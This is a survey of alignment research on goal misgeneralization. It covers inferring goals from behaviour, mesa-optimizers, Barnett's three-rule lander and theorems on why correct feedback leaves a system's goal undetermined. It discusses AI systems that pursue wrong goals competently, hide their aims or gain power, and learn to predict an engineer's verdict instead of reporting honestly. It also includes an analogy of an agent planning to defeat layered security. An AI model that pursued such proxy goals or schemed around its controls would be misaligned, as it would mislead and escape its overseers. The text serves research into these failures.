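The faulty planner illustrates a more general theorem that, for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. Without assumptions about the planner, then, the agent's behaviour doesn't rule out any goal, and it doesn't show whether running past the coin is a goal failure or a capability failure.

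Acting on a wrongly inferred goal could lose reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this loss as regret, the difference between the reward a policy earns and the reward the best possible policy would earn. They use an earlier theorem to show that if a helper has no information about which reward function is true, then whatever it does, its regret on some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible.

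### Why simplicity does not choose between them

Choosing the simplest pair does not reliably identify the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. If a pair fits a policy, running its planner on its reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The fixed rule with no reward needs only a few lines of code beyond the policy, as do the perfect and perverse planners with rewards constructed to fit it. All three are therefore close to the minimum, and a more sensible description can be simpler by at most a small constant.

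Preferring simpler explanations does not distinguish a goal from its opposite either. If a planner and a reward function together fit the behaviour, reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back gives the same policy. This adds only two minus signs to the code. The explanation that an agent seeks coins skilfully is therefore about as simple as the explanation that it hates coins but always picks the worst action for avoiding them.

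Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that for humans the sensible pair is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of human planning would have to include such details. Their argument is mostly qualitative, and it doesn't apply well to the corridor, where "it plans perfectly and wants to go right" is already about as short as a description can be, and the competing descriptions tie on simplicity.

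The descriptions differ more in the real CoinRun. The first uses a reward fitted to the agent's behaviour, which rewards each jump the agent actually makes. The second uses a reward for reaching the right-hand end and leaves the planner to work out the jumps. Most people would find the second description more informative, but that doesn't make it much shorter.

These results do depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations such as finding a maximum or reversing a sign are short. They also consider some other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem, at least if planners can read the code of a reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude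 the three degenerate pairs, but it would let in hybrids that follow a fixed rule in some situations and a made-to-measure reward in others. (Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices avoids a tie only by limiting which devices it counts.)

### How the two axes collapse into one

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger suggested defining a behavioural objective more rigorously as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from unlimited data. In a forum discussion the following year, alignment researchers argued that this definition would erase the distinction between goal failures and capability failures.

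An objective inferred from behaviour with no allowance for mistakes only restates the policy, so a system can never be incompetent at pursuing it. Judging competence by the designers' objective instead doesn't help. An incompetent system also has a behavioural objective, which differs from the designers', so every capability failure would also be a goal failure. In both cases, goals and capabilities are no longer separate dimensions. The inferred objective would also be redundant, because anyone who knew what the system would do in every situation would already know whether it was safe.

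Allowing that an agent can make mistakes lets us separate its goals from its capabilities again, but only if we can tell mistakes from unusual preferences. Using less data doesn't avoid this problem, because many objectives fit any limited record of behaviour.

One reader of *2-D Robustness* asked for an example of a capability failure that wasn't also a goal failure. Another suggested robots that plan by searching for actions that score well on a reward function written by engineers. In unfamiliar surroundings, the search is sometimes too hard and the robot ends up with a bad plan. Suppose such a robot improves its route only by small adjustments and gets stuck in a dead end. An observer who assumed perfect planning would infer that the dead end was its goal, but the engineers could see from the source code that it wasn't.

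The robot in this example has a reward function separate from its search, but the observer's method fails to recover it. The collapse argument is therefore about what we can infer from behaviour, and it leaves open whether a given system has a separate goal.

### Testing the capability separately

Armstrong and Mindermann treat the policy as fixed, but researchers can change a system or give it other tasks. If a little fine-tuning or a new prompt gets the system to do the intended task, it probably had most of the capability already, though this inference is subject to the problems with Shah and colleagues' tuning condition. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* also allows success at a different task to count as evidence, if that task requires the same skill.

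Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave language models tasks with toy blocks and tested each necessary skill separately. From the results they estimated how well a model would do if it used its skills fully, and then calculated:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of skills − random score)

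Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. A random choice gives 15 cm on average, the model averages 17 cm, and it would average 18 cm if it measured as carefully as it does when measuring is its only task. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that is bad at measuring could still score 1 if its towers were as tall on average as its measuring ability allows.

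The eight models tested are now old, but the results show how the method works. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead. No model was perfect on a task that combined planning with building, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their skills allowed. GPT-4o scored lower because it was nearly perfect at building alone but did no better than the others on the combined task.

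This partly restores the distinction, because it separates what a model could not do from what it could do but didn't. But it needs a known goal, and here the goal was in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained models to keep their outputs short. A model that measures each block once might have little motivation to build the tower, or it might be competently pursuing brevity, and its score would be the same. The method also assumes that small tasks require less motivation than large ones.

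Researchers who fine-tune language models and then test them for misalignment face a similar problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes a "capability confound" in tests that compare a model's answers with a reference. If fine-tuning makes a model worse at recalling facts, the model may seem more deceptive or sycophantic even though its disposition hasn't changed. The paper therefore flags any fine-tuned model whose capability score falls more than 5 percentage points below the original model's. Larger drops in capability tended to go with larger changes in measured behaviour.

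The choice of capability test also matters, because a test of knowledge alone can miss a difference in how well models follow instructions. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that a set of fine-tuned models kept their general knowledge, but those in the "wrong" training condition scored about five to eight points lower on following instructions than those in the "true" condition.

### Assumptions about mistakes and goals

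People constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and their judgments often match. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they could not have learned from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions include a view of what counts as roughly rational.

A common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that agents choose better actions more often than worse ones. This excludes the perverse planner. It also makes the coin reward implausible for the corridor agent, since random mistakes would not send it past the coin every time. But the assumption rules out systematic errors, such as mistaking the wall for the coin, and so treats them as goal failures from the start. Vision networks may well make errors of this kind. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, for example, seem to have recognised the same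 yellow line through different colour channels.

Behaviour can identify a goal under strong assumptions, which Arghal and colleagues list: the agent sees everything, maximizes its reward perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter can design environments to test it in. They doubt that these assumptions hold for language models, and their maze experiments suggest why. In some mazes they left a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer who assumed perfect planning would have to conclude that the model valued the key, but the model could also have been distracted while its only goal was to reach the exit.

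Knowing what kind of bias an agent has may not be enough either. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied agents that discount future rewards non-exponentially, as humans seem to do when they discount hyperbolically. They proved that an observer generally can't infer enough about such an agent's reward function to work out which policy would be best for it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that no realistic model of an agent's behaviour will be entirely free of error. This matters less for imitating the agent than for understanding its motives. Behaviour is also a limited guide to what an agent will do elsewhere, even if one assumes that the agent acts on an internal model of the world. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds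 on such predictions in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*.

Another option is to assume that goals are simple. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, treat a goal as simple if its reward function is sparse, meaning that it gives reward in only a few situations. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One picks a policy at random, and the other picks a sparse reward function at random and finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. They consider a policy more goal-directed the more likely the second method is to produce it, relative to the first.

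The corridor is small enough to work this out in a simplified form. With three actions on each of five squares, there are 3^5 = 243 policies, so a random choice produces "always go right" with probability 1/243. If we instead reward one of the 15 combinations of square and action, chosen at random, "always go right" is the best policy only when the reward is for pushing right on the fifth square, which has probability 1/15. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 243/15, or 16.2. A haphazard policy that isn't best for any single reward would have a ratio of 0.

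This excludes the made-to-measure reward, which gives the agent reward on every square. But a policy that goes to the third square and jumps for the coin also has a ratio of 16.2, so sparsity doesn't favour either goal. Only the agent's behaviour favours one over the other, and only because the method assumes near-optimal planning from the start. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that limiting the complexity of the reward alone would not help, because the simplest reward is the zero reward that goes with the fixed rule. The result also depends on how the rewards are sampled.

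### A spectrum of failures

One can also give up the sharp boundary, as supporters of the generalization-focused framing do, and place failures on a spectrum. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, proposed a measure that resembles this. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

"The Hot Mess of AI" splits a model's error into bias, the distance between its average answer and the correct one, and variance, how much its answers scatter. It interprets bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal. It defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by error, which is 0 if a model always gives the same wrong answer and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent. In the paper's experiments, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models made more consistent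 errors than small ones on easy questions, but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a different aim. It cites an experiment in which Hägele and colleagues trained networks of various sizes to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, and the team inferred that networks learn the correct objective before they learn to pursue it steadily. But the smaller networks had more bias because they were worse at the task, not because they were aiming at some other point. A reply on behalf of the team agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

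The objection seems right. The corridor agent misses the coin every time, so its error is all bias, whether its goal is to go right or it mistakes the wall for the coin. The measure is useful for distinguishing systematic failures from erratic ones, but a systematic failure may come from either a wrong goal or a missing capability.

### What a single best description would establish

Whether behaviour can separate a wrong goal from a missing capability therefore depends on which goals the observer considers and which errors they assume the planner can make. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They think measures of goal-directedness in general show only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse that heads for some cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, the corridor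 agent might want to go right, to touch the wall, or to get away from the left-hand end.

In practice, the choice between descriptions isn't arbitrary, because observers rarely know the complete policy, and descriptions that fit the behaviour seen so far may predict different behaviour on the next level. If the only wall were at the left-hand end, an agent that wanted to go right would move away from it, while one that wanted coins but mistook walls for them would move towards it. A description that kept predicting the agent's behaviour in such tests would be useful.

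Even if everyone agreed on the assumptions and only one planner-reward pair fit the behaviour, the network might not contain a separate planner and reward. The equation p(R) = π means only that the planner p, given the reward R, would produce the same actions as the network. For example, a network that outputs "right" whatever it sees behaves exactly like a perfect planner rewarded for going right, but it contains neither a planner nor a reward.

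Examining the inside of a system may reveal its goal when its behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice, who has a strong hand at poker, calls Bob's bet. She might want to win money, or to flatter Bob by losing. If Alice were a program that estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when it was above half, her aim would seem to be money. If the program estimated that chance from Bob's confident manner and called when it was below half, her aim would seem to be to lose. Both programs call in this hand. Reading the code would show which one was running, provided that the variables meant what their names suggested, but the activations of a trained network aren't named.

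## Can a system with no distinct goal inside it misgeneralize in this way?

In 2020 the alignment researcher Matthew Barnett argued that a system can competently pursue the wrong target without storing an objective or searching for ways to achieve one. His example was a short program written by hand, which anyone can read, unlike a trained network's unlabeled activations. He was objecting to the definition of a mesa-optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues had published the year before. Humans were meant to be the prime example of mesa-optimizers, but Barnett thought the definition excluded them, because people rarely choose an action by scoring options against an explicit function.

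### Three rules for landing on red ground

Barnett's example is based on Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft has to come down on a landing pad. A patch of ground is a pad if it lies between two flags, and landing there earns the reward. In Barnett's version, every pad in training is also painted red. The trained system runs in a loop, in which it checks where the red ground is, sets its two thrusters, and checks again:

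| Where the red ground is | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

A stronger push from the right thruster moves the craft left, and a stronger push from the left thruster moves it right. Once the red ground is directly below, both thrusters ease off and the craft descends. These rules are only a sketch, since they ignore speed and tilt, and Barnett did not train a network to see whether it would learn anything like them. The example therefore illustrates what is possible but gives little evidence about what training is likely to produce.

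Now suppose the pads are blue and someone has painted a crater red. The lander steers into the crater as capably as it once steered to the pads.

Barnett at first described the lander as "mistaken" about where the pad was, but then pointed out that this description humanized it. The lander had located the red ground correctly, but the designers didn't want it to go there. Even if the lander received the exact position of every flag, it would still fly to the crater, because none of its rules mentions flags.

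The corridor agent in the previous section could be described as wanting the wrong thing or as failing to recognise the right one. Both descriptions also fit the lander, even though we can see its whole program. One commenter concluded from this that it might be as anthropomorphic to say the lander has goals as to say it makes mistakes.

### Checking the lander against the definitions

The lander clearly fits Langosco and colleagues' informal account, since it earns a low reward while capably doing something else. Whether it counts as goal misgeneralization under their formal Definition 2.1 depends on which devices one allows.

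Suppose the lander chooses among the three thruster settings 20 times, and only the goal of reaching the red patch explains all 20 choices. If the ground has 20 patches and each is equally likely to be the goal, the delivery robot calculation gives an agent mixture of roughly 1 in 400. If the devices are tables that fix one setting for each position in the sky, the device mixture is 1/3^20, or about 1 in 3.5 billion, so the lander counts as an agent. But if the devices are tables that fix one setting for each of the three directions in which the red ground might lie, there are only 3^3 = 27 of them, and one is the lander's own rules. The device mixture is then at least 1/27, so the lander counts as a device.

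Shah and colleagues' definition has no such comparison. The lander meets part of the definition because its behaviour in the new setting is inconsistent with landing between the flags and consistent with landing on red ground, which also earned full reward in training. The definition also requires the lander to be capable of the intended task, meaning that it could quickly learn to do it, and Barnett's description doesn't show whether it could.

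If the part of the program that locates red ground could locate flags just as easily, one small change would be enough, and the thruster rules could stay as they are. If it can detect only colours, the lander would have to learn to recognise flags from scratch, which may be most of the work. A simpler fix is to replace "red" with "blue". The lander would then reach the pads in the new setting, and Shah and colleagues ask only about performance there. So it arguably passes their test, although it would still ignore the flags and would fail again if someone painted the pads green.

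The same fix redirects the lander by changing one word, whereas redirecting the lookup table in the first section meant rewriting almost every row. The lander is therefore close to being causally separable. With a new colour it flies just as well to a different place, and with weaker thrusters it flies worse but still heads for red. But its only internal state is something like "red ground is to the left", which is information about its surroundings, so it has no state that encodes a target separately from its knowledge. The colour detector both fixes the target and provides the lander's perception, so there is no fact about whether replacing "red" with "blue" changes its goal or its perception.

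Barnett's example supports the conclusion that a system without an explicit objective or search can satisfy Shah and colleagues' definition and, on some choices of devices, Langosco and colleagues' definition. It doesn't follow that a system can satisfy either definition when nothing inside it can be changed to redirect it.

### Is this just a failure to generalize?

If three rules are enough for goal misgeneralization, something even simpler may be enough too. In 2020, a reader of Hubinger and colleagues' paper asked on a forum what it added to the familiar fact that machine learning can fail outside its training data. The paper's example was the agent that learned to seek red things because every door in training was red. The reader argued that a "dumb classifier" trained on the same data would fail in the same way. Shown a blue door and a red object that isn't a door, it would detect the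 colours correctly but apply the wrong rule to them. Its capabilities would generalize without its "objective", even though it takes no actions and doesn't search for anything.

The reader is right that the failure comes from training, where redness coincided with the intended target for the classifier, the lander and the maze agent. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard testing cannot give enough assurance about the safety of widely deployed, generally intelligent systems, because networks that perform equally well in training can differ in what they have learned.

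One of the paper's authors largely accepted the point. In this author's view, misaligned mesa-optimizers are a subset of the cases in which capabilities generalize and the objective doesn't, and those cases are a subset of robustness problems. The paper examined misaligned mesa-optimizers, the narrowest group, because the safety problems become more worrying as the group narrows. Another reply was that "generalization failure" suggests a model that has fitted noise, whereas these systems have learned something real and can use it.

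That reply doesn't distinguish the lander from the classifier, since redness was a real feature of the doors too. A better test is how each responds to a disturbance. If a gust blows the lander to the right, the red ground is then on its left, and its rules steer it back. The classifier gives one answer and stops, so it has no course to correct. The effects of a wrong label depend on whoever uses it.

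### Steering without searching

The lander differs from a system that plans in a way that Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, had already described in *Selection vs Control* (2019). Demski thought that people used the word "optimization" for two different things.

*Selection* means trying options and keeping the best. A typical selection algorithm constructs a candidate, such as a set of weights for a neural network, evaluates it, and tries again. It can return to any option, and only its final output matters. *Control* means steering the world towards some outcome in a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile flies only one path, reading its sensors and adjusting its fins along the way. Every adjustment matters because it affects which paths remain open.

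Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer covers selection but not control. Demski agreed that a bottle cap is nothing to worry about but noted that the definition also excludes much more powerful systems. A plant achieves complicated things in a complicated environment with no apparent target stored in it. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is, but if it steers by fixed formulas, it has no goal in the mesa-optimizer sense. A chess program is a controller, because every move in a real game counts, but it chooses each move by searching. Demski thought that systems start to resemble agents somewhere before the point where a controller uses search.

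Barnett's lander is a controller about as complex as a thermostat. An ordinary thermostat stores its target temperature, but Demski observed that one could build a more complicated version, with many sensors and ways of correcting errors, in which no single place represents the target.

Selection is defined by what happens inside a system, and control by how effectively the system affects its surroundings. So an observer can establish that the lander controls where it lands without knowing how it works inside. Demski admitted that the distinction was informal, and suggested that it might be better for classifying ways of analysing systems than for classifying the systems themselves. For example, a chess program can be analysed as selection, by looking at how it searches through moves, or as control, by looking at how it plays.

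Demski's distinction gave the reader another answer in the discussion of the red-door classifier. A misdirected controller reliably steers the world in one direction, which ordinary generalization failures don't usually do. But Demski thought it odd to coin a new term for something that could be called an "impactful generalization failure". A system that searches internally is more clearly a distinct phenomenon, though search alone isn't obviously dangerous. On this view, the combination of internal search and steering most deserves study, and it is fairly likely to occur because a system that can search for plans already has the machinery for complex steering.

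### Does the lander have an objective after all?

Hubinger replied to Barnett that a list of if-then rules could still amount to optimization, with a separate piece of the objective for each situation, and saw no reason to expect objectives to be smooth or uniform. If a network's objective had a few fixed cases, researchers with good interpretability tools should be able to identify them, and most of the difficulty would be in understanding the optimization.

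Barnett answered that anything can be given an objective in this way. Suppose someone has instructions to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One could say that they maximize the probability of being a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails, but it is more natural to say that they follow the instructions. Similarly, one could say that a calculator maximizes the probability of displaying whatever its code makes it display, but that objective would only repeat the code. Barnett thought the distinction mattered in practice because a method for inspecting networks that assumes a stored objective and a search would fail on a system that has neither.

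Barnett seems to be right about the three-rule lander. It never compares two thruster settings, so it does no optimization that a piecewise objective could direct. But the calculator comparison goes too far. "It lands on red ground" predicts where the lander will go if someone moves the crater, without listing the thruster settings. That makes it a useful description of the behaviour, which is enough to meet the 2022 definitions.

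Hubinger was more worried about a different kind of system, in which the objective changes in response to the optimization and then redirects it. People seem to be like this, and Hubinger thought AI systems might be too. With several layers of such feedback, the objective and the search could be very hard to separate. Such a network would have both an objective and a search, which the lander lacks, and might still be less separable than the lander.

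Another co-author of the 2019 paper was willing to give up the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that whatever goals a system has may differ from the criterion training used to select it. The co-author also thought people could talk usefully about goals before anyone had worked out precisely what goals are.

### Rules that call on search

Simple environments can produce something like competent pursuit of the wrong target without optimization. But Hubinger also objected that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk probably require optimization, though he was "pretty uncertain" about this.

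Barnett had anticipated this, noting that the outer loop of if-then rules could call subroutines of any complexity, such as one that proves theorems or one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Such an agent could be extremely competent and still go wrong as the lander does, by applying the rule for one situation in another.

Commenters asked whether this undermined the argument, since computing the fastest route to Paris surely involves search. One of them imagined a creature with rules to cry when in pain, to approach an attractive mate, and otherwise to search for the action that would yield the most grandchildren. Adding the first two rules to a searching agent hardly makes it a different kind of agent. Barnett replied that these agents do search, but the search isn't what has gone wrong. The route planner finds the best route to Paris, and the fault lies in the rule that made Paris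 the destination. One commenter, who had thought Barnett meant agents with no search at all, then withdrew the objection.

Barnett's reply shows that the fault can lie outside the search, but adding a route planner also gives the agent a goal that can be separated from its planning. The planner's destination has to be stored somewhere while it runs. If the rules pass it "the red crater", an internal state encodes that target, and replacing it with "the blue pad" would send the agent to the pad with its planning intact. The three-rule lander has no represented goal, but it also has very little capability. The enlarged agent gets its capability from components that, at least when they plan, take goals as inputs.

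### How far can a system get without search?

The lander example doesn't show whether a highly capable system could also do without search, and there are arguments on both sides. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), part of the same body of work as Hubinger and colleagues' paper, gives a reason to expect search. In a diverse environment, most situations are new. A system that searches can work out a good action at once, whereas training can only correct a policy afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training tends to favour simple algorithms, and that a search procedure can encode a complicated policy very compactly.

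*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) disputes the argument from compactness. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, makes repeated small adjustments to their parameters. The short programs that people write often rely on search because people tend to ignore running time. An extreme case is sorting a list by shuffling it until it is in order. The program is tiny, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles (10!) on average to sort ten items. A network can do only a fixed amount of computation for each output, perhaps 50 steps in sequence, and comparing options leaves less of it for a better rule for choosing directly. Training might therefore produce a "diffuse bundle of heuristics" instead of inner search.

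This argument is weaker for a language model that writes out its reasoning before acting, because it can spend more steps on a harder problem. The essay also acknowledges that training may favour search in tasks with few regularities to exploit, and that a network without search might still represent outcomes internally, as a thermostat does when it compares the actual temperature with the desired one. Showing that a network does not search would therefore not show that it has no represented goal.

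Tasks differ in how much search they need. A hot tub controller could compare all 1,024 on-off schedules for the heater over ten periods, but none would do better than keeping the heater on while the water is too cold and off when it is too hot. One participant in these debates devised a game at the other extreme. It starts with a random string of characters. On each of ten turns, the player adds an A or a B, and a hash function scrambles the string so that the result has no discernible pattern. The player wins if the final string, in binary, begins with a 1. A player who doesn't calculate ahead wins half the time. Computing the results of both letters before the last turn raises this to 3/4, and computing the results of all four combinations for the last two turns raises it to 15/16. No rule of thumb can replace those calculations, though few real tasks have so little pattern.

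Part of the disagreement is about what "search" means. The 2022 essay uses the word only for processes that evaluate many candidates. People search rather little in this sense, since they may consider only a few dozen possibilities when solving a problem. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that the relevant notion is broader. For him, search is a general method that takes a specification of any problem or objective in a wide class and returns a plan. People do this largely by finding subproblems and analogies. Wentworth's notion matters more for separability, because a method that accepts many different objectives has to keep the objective separate from the method. If high capability requires this kind of search, highly capable systems will have something like a place for a goal, even if they compare few options.

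Learning can also make a system capable. Some networks keep improving at a task after training, when their parameters are fixed, because they carry information forward in their activations. A commenter on a report of one such network suggested that it might only be following a simple rule, such as choosing the image that had recently earned the most reward in 90% of cases and choosing at random in the rest. Demski accepted that the network might not be searching, but thought that one that had learned a general way of learning would be more worrying than a thermostat, since it could adapt to new situations and behave in ways nobody had seen before.

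A system can also combine search and rules. Another commenter compared three prisoners. Alice plans her escape all day. Carol never thinks about escaping but would walk out through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on his escape for one. If the prison has five independent layers of security, each 90% reliable, Carol has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding them all open. Bob will look for a plan that defeats all five at once, so to the prison's architect he is much more like Alice. Someone replied that the definition still affects the remedy. If researchers expect to find a single objective in a network's weights and check whether it is the right one, their method might work for Alice but miss Bob.

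## Why is competent pursuit of a wrong goal held to be worse than a breakdown, and what does that assume?

Barnett's lander is not dangerous, whether or not it has a goal. The worry is that a far more capable system could fail in the same way with much worse results. The argument for this worry, as Shah and colleagues and others make it, needs five premises:

1. Training leaves the target undetermined, because correct feedback in the training situations fits more than one target.
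2. Competence survives the distribution shift, so the system goes on acting capably when its target turns out to be wrong.
3. Competent pursuit of a wrong target does more harm than a breakdown.
4. A system with a wrong target will gain power or hide its aims.
5. The problem grows as systems become more capable.

If all five are true, developers could give a system only correct feedback and still produce one that does great harm. The claims about power, hidden aims and growth would matter much less if any of the first three were false. Experiments on small systems provide direct evidence about the first three.

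### Training leaves the target undetermined

In Shah and colleagues' general framework, two settings of a network's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, can both score well in training but give different outputs in a new situation. The score depends only on outputs for the training data, so it doesn't favour either setting. Training may therefore produce θ₂ even if only θ₁ does what the designers want in every situation.

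The lookup tables that could control the delivery robot show how much the data can leave open. On a floor of 20 by 20 squares, if the matching door is always the red one, the robot and the door can be in 400 × 399 = 159,600 different arrangements, and a table needs one row for each. When the two doors are on different squares, there are about 63.5 million further arrangements. Training in buildings where the matching door is always red can test only the 159,600 rows, or 0.25% of the total. A table for reaching red doors and a table for reaching matching doors can agree on every one of those rows and send the robot to different places in all the others. (A network generalizes from the cases it has met, as a table does not, so this counts what the data leaves open and doesn't predict what a network would learn.)

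An agent can keep a wrong goal throughout training even when the data contains evidence against it. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent moves around a grid with apples, shields and monsters that chase it. An apple earns 1 point and a collision with a monster loses 1 point. A shield earns nothing, but it destroys a monster that hits the agent carrying it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time, so collecting shields was a good policy. When the agent was then run for 200 steps, it had often destroyed every monster by the later steps but kept collecting shields, and it got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

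The agent had earned points in training for eating some apples and never for picking up a shield, but that was not enough to determine what goal it learned. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

More varied training therefore helps, as it did when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small share of CoinRun levels. But designers have to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that arranged Alice's meetings with friends before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she liked to meet in restaurants. The goals "arrange meetings where Alice prefers" and "arrange meetings in restaurants" led to the same bookings until the pandemic began. Many other conditions, such as the absence of a major world war, stay the same throughout any training run, and nobody can list them all in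 advance.

### A proof that correct feedback is not enough

Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues made this argument precise in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The paper is mainly about how to train a system to report honestly what it believes about things its developers can't check, but one result covers goal misgeneralization in general.

Friedl and colleagues describe an environment as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, together with a utility function U, which gives the score used in training. A distribution shift is a change in how some of the variables behave. In one of their examples, a system answers questions about the weather from a station's reports, then learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. A capable system would stop relying on the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements. They therefore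 define an agent as a map from each possible shift to a policy, rather than as a single policy.

An agent is *robustly capable* if, for every shift, no other policy would have a higher expected utility than the one it gives. It can also be robustly capable on a limited set of situations, such as the set S that developers use in training. Two further definitions describe how another utility function, Ũ, can relate to U:

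- The training environment is *ambiguous* between U and Ũ if both functions have the same optimal policies in every situation in S.
- Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if there is some shift under which every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U.

For the delivery robot, U could reward reaching the matching door and Ũ could reward reaching the red door. The training buildings don't distinguish between the two functions, which diverge in the building where the matching door is blue.

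The lemma on misgeneralizing agents assumes that training may return any agent that is robustly capable on S. Under that assumption, if the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, training may return an agent that misgeneralizes. To see why, suppose an agent is optimal for Ũ under every shift. U and Ũ have the same optimal policies in the training situations, so the agent is also optimal for U there, and training may return it. Under the shift where the functions diverge, the agent still does as well as possible by Ũ, and so does very badly by U.

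The impossibility theorem applies the lemma to honesty. Suppose a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label in the training data is right. "Give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" then have the same optimal policies. They come apart on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce one that predicts the engineer's verdict when the developers wanted one that says what it believes. Perfect feedback in training doesn't prevent this, provided that the engineer would make a mistake in some situation outside it. (If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, Friedl and colleagues prove that every robustly capable agent will reproduce them, but the fault then lies in the feedback.)

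The lemma requires no particular structure inside the agent. It treats an agent as a map from shifts to policies, and Ũ is a function for describing those policies. Two lookup tables, one for red doors and one for matching doors, would satisfy the lemma if the doors and the robot were the only things that could move. The relevant separability is across models, meaning that the same training could have produced either table. The theorem about honesty also assumes something about the agent's knowledge, since an honest answer has to match what the agent believes. Friedl and colleagues allow this knowledge to be implicit, and the assumption doesn't require the agent to represent a goal.

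The lemma shows only that a bad outcome is possible. It depends mainly on the assumption that training may return *any* robustly capable agent, but real training methods have biases that make some agents much more likely than others. Shah and colleagues concede that their account doesn't predict which target a network will learn. There is some evidence that chance can determine the target in real training, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents differed only in random seed and ended up with different preferences. No proof of this kind can show how often this happens in large systems.

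Both versions of the argument also assume that training scores a system only on its outputs. Shah and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead examine a network's computation and select models that give good outputs for good reasons. Researchers can choose between θ₁ and θ₂ this way only if something inside the two networks shows which target each will pursue. The problem can arise without this, because the target can be undetermined even in a system with no goal inside it.

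### Does competence survive the shift?

The lemma does not support the premise that competence survives. A robot that is perfect in the training buildings and drives into walls everywhere else is also robustly capable on S, so under the same assumption training may return it too. In the table, this robot would have sensible moves in the 159,600 rows that training can test and random moves in the other 63.5 million.

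Friedl and colleagues try to exclude such cases by saying that an agent misgeneralizes its goal only if it is robustly capable in the new situations, as measured by some other utility function. But their definition doesn't limit what that function may be, so, as with behavioural objectives, some function will reward whatever the broken robot does. To exclude the robot, they would have to allow only functions that describe a recognisable task, such as reaching red doors.

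Whether competence survives must therefore be tested by experiment. It survived in CoinRun and in the sphere-visiting task, but these examples are weak evidence of how often that happens. Shah and colleagues chose them partly because they wanted each model to keep clear capabilities in the new setting and be near-optimal at some non-trivial task there. They also designed many of the examples to produce goal misgeneralization, and they say that such examples provide little information about how likely it is in practice.

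The variety of the training data probably explains much of the pattern. CoinRun's training levels had different obstacles, so an agent that had memorized one route would have failed. But the coin was always at the far right, so training never tested whether the agent would leave its usual course to get it. The sphere-visiting agent broke down when the experimenters flipped its view, presumably because its view had always been upright in training. If this explanation is right, an agent in a new environment stays competent but pursues the wrong goal when training varied the conditions its skills had to handle but kept the proxy tied to the intended goal. This explanation doesn't require the network to store its skills and its goal in different places.

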